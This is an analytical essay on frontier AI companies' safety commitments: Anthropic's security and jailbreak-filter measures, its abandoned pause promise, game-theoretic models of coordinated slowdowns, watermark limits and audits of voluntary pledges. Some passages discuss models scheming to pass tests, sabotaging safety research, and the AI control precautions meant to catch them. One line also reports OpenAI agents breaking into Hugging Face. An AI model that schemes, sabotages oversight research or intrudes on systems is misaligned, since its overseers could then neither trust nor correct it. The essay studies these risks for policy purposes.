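The filters did not have to catch everything. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that someone building such a weapon would mostly need repeated help over a long period, so one leaked fact would matter little. The main danger was a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that reliably gets past its defences. Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who found one and planned to strengthen the filters within days or weeks of each discovery. Testers found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic found remedies for them. The company could hardly have kept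 a promise that no jailbreak would ever succeed, but it had promised to resist persistent attempts, and quick repairs count towards that.

To protect the weights, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, many of which other careful companies already used. For instance, an employee who wants access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access is temporary. Anthropic had expected to need 5–10% of its staff for security, and it met its standard with 5.2%. The most unusual control, which Anthropic called "preliminary", was a limit on outgoing data like the one in the level 5 draft.

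The choice of which attackers to defend against mattered at least as much as the controls. Anthropic excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, as well as about ten other groups with comparable abilities. It also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone at the company who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. RAND's level 3 covers disgruntled employees without that exception. Anthropic therefore doesn't promise protection against an engineer who works with the weights every day, although the rule requiring a second person's approval provides some.

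Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise this kind of policy in 2023 and later joined Anthropic to work on it, has written that people there were confused about what "ASL-3 security" meant. One interpretation was achievable but not very ambitious, and a more ambitious one was out of reach. The phrase "most attackers" allows both interpretations. Most attackers by number are amateurs and criminals, whom good conventional security can usually stop. But someone thinking of the attackers with the strongest reasons to steal a frontier model would put intelligence services near the top.

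Karnofsky thought the filters were a better target because they were ambitious and turned out to be achievable. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without a policy of this kind, since the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. He was defending Anthropic's decision to drop its more demanding promises, so he had reason to stress their faults. But the policy's treatment of insiders suggests he was right about the ambiguity.

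Anthropic planned a fourth level of protections, designed to defend against states. It expected to need them for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research. In May 2025 it had not yet written down what this level would involve. By early 2026 Anthropic's leaders thought such models could well arrive within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protections ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

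This is partly a claim about cost, since Anthropic could presumably make its weights much safer by giving up most of its business. Karnofsky thinks doing so would be wrong.

### Showing that a very capable model is safe

In the same 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to present an "affirmative case" if a model could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The case would explain how Anthropic had reduced to acceptable levels the risks from misaligned models, which have goals their developers did not intend. The most demanding version is a high-assurance safety case, which is a structured, auditable argument that an AI system is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe when used as the company plans.

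Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated in 2025 that frontier developers had less than a 20% chance of producing such a case in time. His estimate assumed that within four years one of them would build AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. He suggested limiting the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, to 0.25% over a company's whole lifetime. He noted that no company had clearly promised to meet such a standard, though some people in AI safety acted as if companies would.

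Part of Greenblatt's reasoning is that a thief could run the model without any of the developer's precautions, so the argument for safety would very probably need level 5 security. He doubted that any company could achieve this within four years, at least without crippling its productivity.

Greenblatt's other main concern is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals and behaves well only to avoid detection. Tests have trouble ruling this out because a scheming model would try to pass them. He gave about a 15% chance to an optimistic case in which all the evidence looked favourable. Even then, he would put the probability of scheming at around 3%, and the company would have to reduce the risk twelvefold to reach 0.25%.

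The company could try to do this through AI control, meaning precautions that stop a model from doing serious harm even if it is scheming. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that no affordable precautions would justify a tenfold reduction. A tenfold reduction from 3% would still leave 0.3%, just above the limit.

These figures are one person's judgements, and other researchers consider scheming less likely. But a researcher who thought it four times less likely would start from 0.75% and still need a threefold reduction. Loosening the limit to 5% would help more, because the optimistic case would then pass on scheming without further argument, although Greenblatt thought the company would probably still need level 5 security.

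A model can also be safe without anyone being able to show it. Even if there is an 80% chance that scheming never becomes a problem, companies do not necessarily have an 80% chance of making a convincing safety case, because the evidence may look much the same whether or not the model is scheming.

The best reply to Greenblatt is that AI could do much of the missing work. Before a company builds the most capable model, it will have slightly weaker ones that can speed up research on safety and security. On optimistic assumptions, Greenblatt allowed for about six extra years' worth of research from this. But about five of those years would come from models that make research ten times as fast, and the company would first have to show that these models were not sabotaging the research.

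That problem is less serious when people can check the results. A computer can verify a proof that software meets its specification, no matter who wrote the proof. RAND's plan for secure data centres already uses mathematical verification for critical components, so even untrusted models could contribute a lot to level 5 security. Research on scheming is much harder to check, because it often ends in a judgement about what a model would do if it thought nobody was watching. AI labour therefore addresses Greenblatt's concern about theft better than his concern about scheming.

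Anthropic has since taken on the easier task of describing, in its risk reports, whatever risk its models pose. A company can always write an honest report, even if it has to say that it does not know how large the risk is. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to restrict its models if it could not show that it had the required safeguards, but a report of high risk does not by itself require it to stop anything.

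### Marks that nobody can remove

The companies that made pledges to the White House in 2023 also promised to develop robust ways for people to tell whether AI had produced a recording, picture or video. They could use watermarks, which are patterns in the content that software can detect, or provenance records, which accompany a file and show where it came from. The European Union's AI Act, which also covers text, requires providers to mark what their systems generate in a machine-readable form that is effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible".

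Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved a limit on how robust a watermark can be in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023). They call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the content. Their proof assumes that an attacker can judge whether another version of the content is as good as the original, and can produce a wide range of versions of similar quality. Under these assumptions, no strong watermark can exist, even if the developer keeps the detection method secret.

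The result is less surprising given that a detector is useful only if it rarely mistakes human work for a machine's. If it is to flag fewer than one human author in 10,000, nearly everything a person might write must lack the mark. For any marked essay, a great many unmarked essays will then be just as good.

Watermarks still have some use despite the proof, because most people who share a picture have no reason to attack its mark, and those without suitable tools would fail if they tried. But as Zhang and colleagues argue, progress in AI is likely to make the proof's assumptions easier to meet. More engineering should bring level 5 security closer, whereas a company that promises a permanent watermark and hopes to invent one later will probably find the promise harder to keep as time passes.

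Rewording the promise can make it feasible. No company can guarantee that "people will always be able to identify AI-generated pictures". It can promise that pictures from its own products will carry a watermark, that the watermark will survive resizing and ordinary compression in, say, 95% of tests, and that the public will have a tool to detect it. The new version covers only the company's own products because other developers' models may not add a watermark, and it includes a figure that testers can check.

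A qualifying phrase limits the European Union's demand to what existing technology allows, unlike rules meant to force invention. But a provider with a weak watermark can claim that nothing better is feasible, and a regulator would need considerable expertise to prove otherwise. A numerical standard for how well a watermark survives ordinary handling leaves less to argue about, but it does not protect against a determined forger. Under either wording, a watermark is good evidence that a picture came from AI, but a picture without one may still be AI-generated.

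## Promises that depend on what competitors do

A company that lacks a promised safeguard can still keep its word by stopping work until it has one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to do this from September 2023 to February 2026. Anthropic could have kept the promise but dropped it because its leaders had concluded that a company pausing alone would fall behind without making anyone safer.

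### How the promise to pause arose

Anthropic was the first company to publish a frontier safety framework. Under its 2023 policy, it would pause developing and releasing its models if they were about to reach the next capability level and the required safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

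The first version had a narrow escape clause. As GovAI recounts, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and if AI could help to stop it. The second version, which took effect in October 2024, broadened the clause. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections, but it would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. An ordinary competitor could therefore release Anthropic from its promise, but the clause was in a footnote, and many people kept treating the promise as unconditional.

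Escape clauses were part of the original design. METR suggested them in 2023 so that cautious companies would not slow down while others rushed ahead. A company that used its clause was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

Anthropic rewrote its policy before it had to make that admission, though it was getting close to one of the policy's thresholds. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Anthropic published the new policy two weeks later.

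### Version 3.0

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic explained the policy change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

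Anthropic's unilateral commitments now include keeping the existing ASL-3 protections or better ones. Its recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding. For example, once AI can dramatically speed up AI research, every frontier developer should be able to argue strongly that even top-tier states could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic expects this to require roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels.

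GovAI points out that under its old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic added two kinds of document to make up for the lost promise. One is the Risk Report, which must cover all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a long argument that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and Claude's review of that argument.

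The policy also has rules for going ahead when the risk from the industry as a whole is high. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk, it must compare itself with its competitors and report what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, must approve the report.

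The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding public goals that Anthropic intended to be ambitious but achievable. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched the combined efforts of the outsiders in its reward programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

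### What remains of the promise

None of the four revisions up to July 2026 restored the promise to pause. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, released in April, that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, released in July, revised the threshold for automated AI research again and narrowed the group of employees entitled to see unredacted reports.

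An appendix still contains a conditional promise to delay. It applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models can make such an argument, it will also delay if necessary to match their safety. If a single competitor finds a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

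These conditions leave out the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor's safety is poor or unknown. This stopped being a distant concern in November 2026, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told investors it had met the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build, and did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold. But even a model that clearly crossed it would probably not oblige Anthropic to wait. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote later that month that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With a gap that small, Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that nobody else was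 close.

### Karnofsky's case against pausing alone

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea. He wanted these policies to push companies into building safeguards and to give regulators something to copy. A substantial voluntary pause was not one of his main aims, and he regrets that the early policy gave such a strong impression of promising one.

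He believes some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than a warning. In the politics of early 2026, he expected a lone pause to make Anthropic look deluded while helping its competitors recruit staff and raise money. He also thinks a company has more influence when it is winning, because others are more likely to accept a slowdown backed by regulation if they don't expect to win without one.

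The old promise would also have required Anthropic to pause when it first believed its models were dangerous, probably well before it could convince anyone else. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone might be right in some future circumstances, but he has very little confidence that anyone can specify those circumstances in advance, and would rather not commit the company based on a guess about them.

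A simple model shows what this argument depends on. Let $q$ be the chance that Anthropic, if it carries on, is the first to build a dangerously capable system. Let $r_A$ be the risk of catastrophe if Anthropic gets there first and $r_B$ the risk if a competitor does. Suppose that a pause by Anthropic has a chance $s$ of bringing about a joint slowdown, which would reduce the risk to $r_C$, and otherwise hands the lead to a competitor. If carrying on would never bring about a joint slowdown, pausing lowers the total risk when

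$$s\,(r_B - r_C) > q\,(r_B - r_A)$$

Suppose the risk is 20% if Anthropic is first, 40% if a competitor is first and 10% after a joint slowdown, and Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first. Pausing then reduces the risk only if it has more than a 22% chance of getting competitors to slow down too. If Anthropic is only slightly safer than its competitors, with a risk of 35%, that threshold falls to about 6%.

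Karnofsky evidently thinks $s$ is low. Some of his critics think it is higher, or doubt that Anthropic is so much safer than its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's safety standard woefully inadequate and argues that its efforts to stay in front induce others to race too. If so, Anthropic's choice to carry on causes part of the danger from competitors, and the model above makes that choice look better than it is.

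### The critics' case

Much of the anger in February 2026 was about what Anthropic had led people to believe. One critic recalled employees telling him, on more than a dozen occasions, that the policy bound the company in advance so that it could not give in to temptation later. They had contrasted it with vaguer promises and invited him to hold Anthropic to it. Others objected that people had relied on the promise, even when choosing where to work.

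Karnofsky replied that this was probably partly true, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. The evidence for the dozen conversations is one person's account. However, GovAI's staff, though largely sympathetic to the new policy, concluded that Anthropic had given the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

Critics also objected that Anthropic could not have been committed to pausing if it could rewrite the policy whenever pausing looked unwise. Karnofsky had always expected such a new kind of document to change fundamentally. But readers who knew that Anthropic would revise the policy could reasonably have expected it to adjust the safeguards, not to drop the commitment to pause without them.

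The critics' strongest point is that pausing was possible. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer). That is a reason for not wanting to pause, but competitors could not prevent Anthropic from keeping its old policy, because the policy covered only Anthropic's own models.

Some critics also rejected the idea that Anthropic had to accept the political climate as it was. A leading developer that publicly called a pause possible and desirable might help create the political will that Karnofsky found missing. The critics noted, too, that Anthropic's leaders stood to become very rich when the company went public. That is a reason to want people without shares to check the argument against pausing, though it doesn't refute the argument.

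### GovAI's three options

GovAI compares three options Anthropic had. The first was to keep the promise and pause when the safeguards weren't ready, which would have meant falling behind. The second was to keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would have given Anthropic a reason to play down how much risk its own models added. The third was to drop the promise, explain why and offer more transparency in return. GovAI prefers the third because it thinks honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that a company won't follow in practice. Its staff had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

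They still saw drawbacks to the change. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger, whereas a company that reports a high risk and then justifies a release will not cause the same alarm. They also worried that the many companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding any Risk Reports or Roadmaps.

The comparison leaves out a promise to pause for a limited time. Anthropic could have promised to stop training for, say, two months whenever it reached a threshold without the recommended safeguards, and to publish its reasons. The pause would give governments and competitors a clear warning and time to respond, and Anthropic could plausibly absorb the setback, though two months would be too short to build security that could keep out state attackers.

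### When "we will if they will" can work

Whether a company should pause alone, promise to pause if others do, or promise nothing depends on what its competitors want. In each of the game theory examples below, companies A and B choose between pausing and racing. The first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better.

| Game | Both pause | A pauses, B races | A races, B pauses | Both race |
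| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assurance game | (4, 4) | (0, 3) | (3, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Prisoner's dilemma | (3, 3) | (0, 4) | (4, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Unwilling rival | (4, 1) | (0, 3) | (3, 0) | (2, 2) |

In the assurance game, each company would rather pause than race if it expects the other to pause. Only distrust keeps them racing. If A thinks B will pause with probability $p$, it expects $4p$ from pausing and $3p + 2(1-p)$ from racing, so it should pause when

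$$4p > 2 + p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

A promise to pause if the other company does works well here, because a company that believes the promise has no reason to exploit it. A visible pause by A alone would also work, because B would then get 4 by joining and 3 by continuing to race.

Pausing becomes harder with more companies, even if all of them want to pause. Suppose each of A's four competitors will independently pause with 90% probability, and the pause fails if even one of them keeps racing. The chance that all four pause is $0.9^4$, or about 66%, which is slightly too low for A to take the risk.

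In the prisoner's dilemma, both companies again prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each does best by racing while the other pauses. If A pauses, B gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If A races, B gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. An unenforced promise to pause if the other does therefore can't be relied on, because the company that made it would gain by breaking it.

The promise can still work if the companies can catch each other cheating and have enough to lose. Suppose each month matters to them $\delta$ times as much as the month before, and cheating goes unnoticed for $k$ months, after which both race for good. The cheat gains one point a month until the other notices (4 instead of 3) and loses one point a month from then on (2 instead of 3). Keeping the bargain is at least as good as cheating if

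$$\delta^k \geq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, the bargain holds if cheating is detected within six months but not if detection takes seven. Companies that expect the next few months to decide who wins will care much less about later months, so they would need to detect cheating far sooner. Alternatively, a government could fine a company for racing while the other pauses. Any fine worth more than one point makes joining a pause more attractive than exploiting it and turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

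If B is an unwilling rival, it prefers a joint race to a joint pause, perhaps because it expects to win or doesn't believe in the danger. Trust and inspection won't help, because B would turn down the bargain even if it were certain that A would keep it. A can sincerely promise to pause if B does, but it will never have to, because B won't pause. To get a joint pause, A would need to change B's payoffs, perhaps by paying B to cooperate. Since a joint pause is worth two points more to A and one point less to B than a joint race, a binding deal in which A paid B between one and two points would leave both better off. A law that bound both companies would also work.

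Karnofsky explicitly rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of today's industry. He describes competitors who would welcome a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, which best fits the case of the unwilling rival. Critics who hoped that a lone pause would lead others to pause were assuming something closer to an assurance game.

Other people at the companies see a prisoner's dilemma. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted an OpenAI researcher who thought companies must coordinate on slowing down to survive. In an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and that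 both their companies endorsed it within hours. Turning to a government makes sense if companies want a joint slowdown but don't trust one another to stick to it.

In June, Anthropic said the temptation to cheat on a pause would be enormous, because whoever kept going while the others paused could take the lead. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic thought a credible slowdown would require several leading companies in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped.

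The answer may also depend on how much companies have to give up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first and partly because of the benefits it would bring. The second reason would apply even if everyone stopped. Anthropic may therefore be unwilling to halt completely even if its rivals did, but it seems more willing to slow down moderately if it is assured that they will too.

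### Conditions in other companies' frameworks

Other companies have also made their promises depend on what competitors do. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must also judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer.

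Google DeepMind was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its framework. It warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones, but set no test for deciding when they had. In the framework it published the same month, Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes it had listed. If a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's would no longer be unique, and the duty to stop could disappear without Meta invoking an exception.

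Companies know little about their competitors' unreleased models and security, so it matters what a promise requires when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards until it confirms that a competitor lacks them. Under its current policy, Anthropic has to delay only once it has strong evidence about its competitors. OpenAI's promise is stronger on paper because, unlike Anthropic's, it still applies when the evidence is unclear, though OpenAI decides what counts as confirmation.

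### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

GovAI had worried in the spring that other companies would follow Anthropic. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. Its reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all been "moving the goalposts" by weakening or eliminating earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds.

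Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They worked mainly from public policies, research and disclosures, along with a survey that five of the companies completed. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.

Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek and Mistral. As a group, the companies did worst on existential safety, which concerns their plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

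The grades depend on the reviewers' priorities. Several of the seven reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates who are very worried about advanced AI, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Mistral complained that the index penalises companies that release their model weights and leave customers to add their own controls. The finding about pauses is less open to this objection, since anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

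It is harder to tell whether the other companies were imitating Anthropic, because all of them faced the same competition and Google DeepMind had made its promises conditional a year before Anthropic rewrote its own. The finding also doesn't show whether companies gave up promises that were impossible to keep or just expensive. A promise to pause was nearly always possible to keep, but expensive.

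### A delay that nobody had promised

In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe a policy like Anthropic's would make any frontier developer pause or slow down significantly on its own. Nine months later Anthropic slowed down on its own, though no policy required it to. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks so that it could improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called for slower progress in the field that September, and its sequel announced the delay on 30 November.

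Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to research how to make later models more capable. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay in training, and Lotz reports that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

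Some commenters on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) were suspicious. One asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought a false announcement would be so serious that an employee would expose it.

If the delay is real, it weakens the claim that a company in this race cannot pause alone. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, and Anthropic gave up that time voluntarily less than two weeks after going public, when it had new shareholders to please. It could have promised a delay of this length in February. But a six-week delay is little evidence that the company could survive the years-long pause the old policy might have required.

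## Whether outsiders can tell that a company kept its promise

Readers of Anthropic's announcement could not confirm that the company had delayed its next model. Outsiders cannot verify most other safety promises either, because a company can keep one without publishing evidence or break one without anyone noticing.

The most detailed outside attempt to check whether companies kept their promises covers the White House pledges. Seven companies made them in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

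### Thirty yes-or-no questions

The eight pledges cover red-teaming, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI on problems such as climate change. They rarely specify how much of each is enough. Wang and colleagues used the wording of the pledges to break them down into 30 yes-or-no questions and set criteria for answering yes.

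The seventh pledge was especially vague. Companies promised "generally" to empower their trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, advance privacy, protect children and manage AI's risks proactively. Wang and colleagues turned the pledge into four questions.

| Question | An example of what earned a yes | Companies with a yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the company empower its trust and safety team? | Making the team's assessments part of preparing a launch | 2 of 16 |
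| Does it advance AI safety research? | Anthropic's research on how to supervise models | 12 of 16 |
| Does it take steps to advance privacy? | Amazon's research on private text generation | 10 of 16 |
| Does it take steps to protect children? | Adobe's use of software that detects known abuse images | 11 of 16 |

To get a yes on the first question, a company had to identify the team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. No separate question covers the last part of the pledge, managing AI's risks proactively. That part arguably matters most, but it is hard to say what would count as a yes.

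Two of the researchers separately answered all 30 questions for each company, and their answers matched in 363 of 480 cases, or 76%. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the scores still involved a lot of judgement. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the pledges. The whole team discussed each disputed case and agreed on a score.

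The average company scored about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content and 64% on public reporting, but only 35% on red-teaming and 34% on rewards for reporting flaws. The lowest average was 17%, for securing model weights, where eleven companies scored zero.

### What a zero means

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public document from the company itself. They ignored leaks and press reports, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. Yet only the pledge on public reporting required companies to publish this information. A zero for weight security could mean that a company had poor security or that it kept its defences secret from potential thieves. Anthropic got no credit for limiting access to its weights, because its policy described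 tools for managing access but didn't specifically mention the weights.

How much a zero reveals depends on whether a company that had kept the promise would have advertised the fact. Suppose half of all companies have a programme to detect disloyal employees, and 30% of those publicise it. The chance that a silent company has one is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 41\%$$

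so silence has barely lowered the estimate. A reward scheme for outsiders is different, because it's useless unless outsiders hear of it. If 95% of companies with such a scheme publicise it, the same calculation gives a silent company only a 5% chance of having one. On this reasoning, the eight zeros for reward schemes are more damaging than the eleven for weight security.

Some pledges also didn't fit the companies that made them. Half of the sixteen companies did not make models that produce sound or pictures, so they got full credit by default for marking such content. Anthropic gained four points this way. Without those four questions, its score would fall from 80% to 77%.

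The figures for weight security depend on a similar decision about how to score Palantir, which mostly builds software around other companies' models. The headline average of 17% counts Palantir as a zero, but the detailed scores give it full marks, which would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies with zero. Meta was also an awkward case because it published the weights of its main models, so it had little to protect after each release.

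A positive assessment can also mislead. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for constructive steps even if their other conduct undermined those steps. Meta got its point for protecting children by working with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, thought a reward scheme arguably satisfied the pledge even if it excluded many problems with AI models. Google, Microsoft and Meta had schemes that excluded jailbreaks.

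High scores also don't show that the pledges changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed next averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the pledges better. They recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would count as success, suit each company's role, and require a public report on what the company did, for example after six months.

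### Promises of process and promises of outcome

The White House placed the first two pledges under the heading "Ensuring Products are Safe Before Introducing Them to the Public". Safety is an outcome, but the companies promised only the processes of testing their products and sharing information. A company can do both and still release something dangerous. OpenAI tested GPT-4o before releasing it in May 2024, as promised, but Transformer cites a report that the company rushed its internal testing through in one week. According to a whistleblower, OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

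Process promises are easier to check because the promised acts usually leave a record. Outsiders can see whether a report is on a company's website, and a committee has members and minutes. A low risk of catastrophe leaves no such record. Suppose a company promises to keep the risk below 1% a year. If the risk were exactly 1%, the chance of getting through $n$ years without a catastrophe would be $0.99^n$, which drops below 5% only after 298 years. Confirming the promise at the usual 95% confidence level would therefore take about three centuries without a catastrophe.

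A company that promises to follow a process may be promising something it would have done anyway. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, which also helps advertise the models. A company can also create a committee and then ignore it, which sociologists call decoupling.

California obtained both kinds of promise from OpenAI in October 2025, when the company restructured. The California Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that safety "will be prioritized". It is hard to imagine an inspection that could confirm this. The binding agreement also required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to the newsletter Shopifreaks, which summarised Politico's reporting in *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face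 hack* (2026). An inspector could easily confirm that the committee existed and met, but nine months after the restructuring, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Some outcomes are easier to check, particularly when a failure has a victim. For example, Hugging Face noticed the break-in and told OpenAI. A company can also promise an outcome that testers can measure, such as blocking 95% of a published set of attacks. Such a promise avoids the 300-year problem, though blocking known attacks is only indirect evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

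### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, the same month as the first White House pledges, OpenAI made a promise that required no new science and no help from competitors. It created a team under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than people. OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. ("Compute" means computing power.)

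Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Most of this evidence is anonymous, but Leike's statement supports it.

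The wording could be read in several ways. According to Fortune's sources, the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it at the end. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, it could have reserved 20,000 of them for all four years, or provided the equivalent of 20,000 chips for one year, an average of 5,000 at a time over the four years. If its stock of chips had doubled every year, the team would have received about 5% of all the computing power over the period under the first reading and just over 1% under the second.

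Outsiders couldn't check any of these readings. They didn't know how much computing power OpenAI had secured or how much the team had used. They also had no agreed definition of alignment research, so OpenAI could have counted work by other teams. On the most generous reading, the company still had until July 2027 to provide the rest.

An auditor could have settled most of this. Large computing clusters record which jobs run on which chips, and OpenAI could have published its July 2023 total or shown it to an accountant in confidence. OpenAI could have kept this promise and proved that it had, but if Fortune's sources are right, it chose not to give the team the chips.

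### When the law binds a company to its own framework

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have used, or plan to use, more than $10^{26}$ operations to train a model.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the security of unreleased weights. But the law lets the company decide where the thresholds lie and how strong the safeguards must be. The company can also get out of a promise by revising its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the law requires policies and reports but does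 not make developers liable for harm that follows.

The law gives outsiders more evidence to judge by than the White House pledges did. With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It may redact sensitive details but must keep the unredacted versions for five years, which would help a later investigation.

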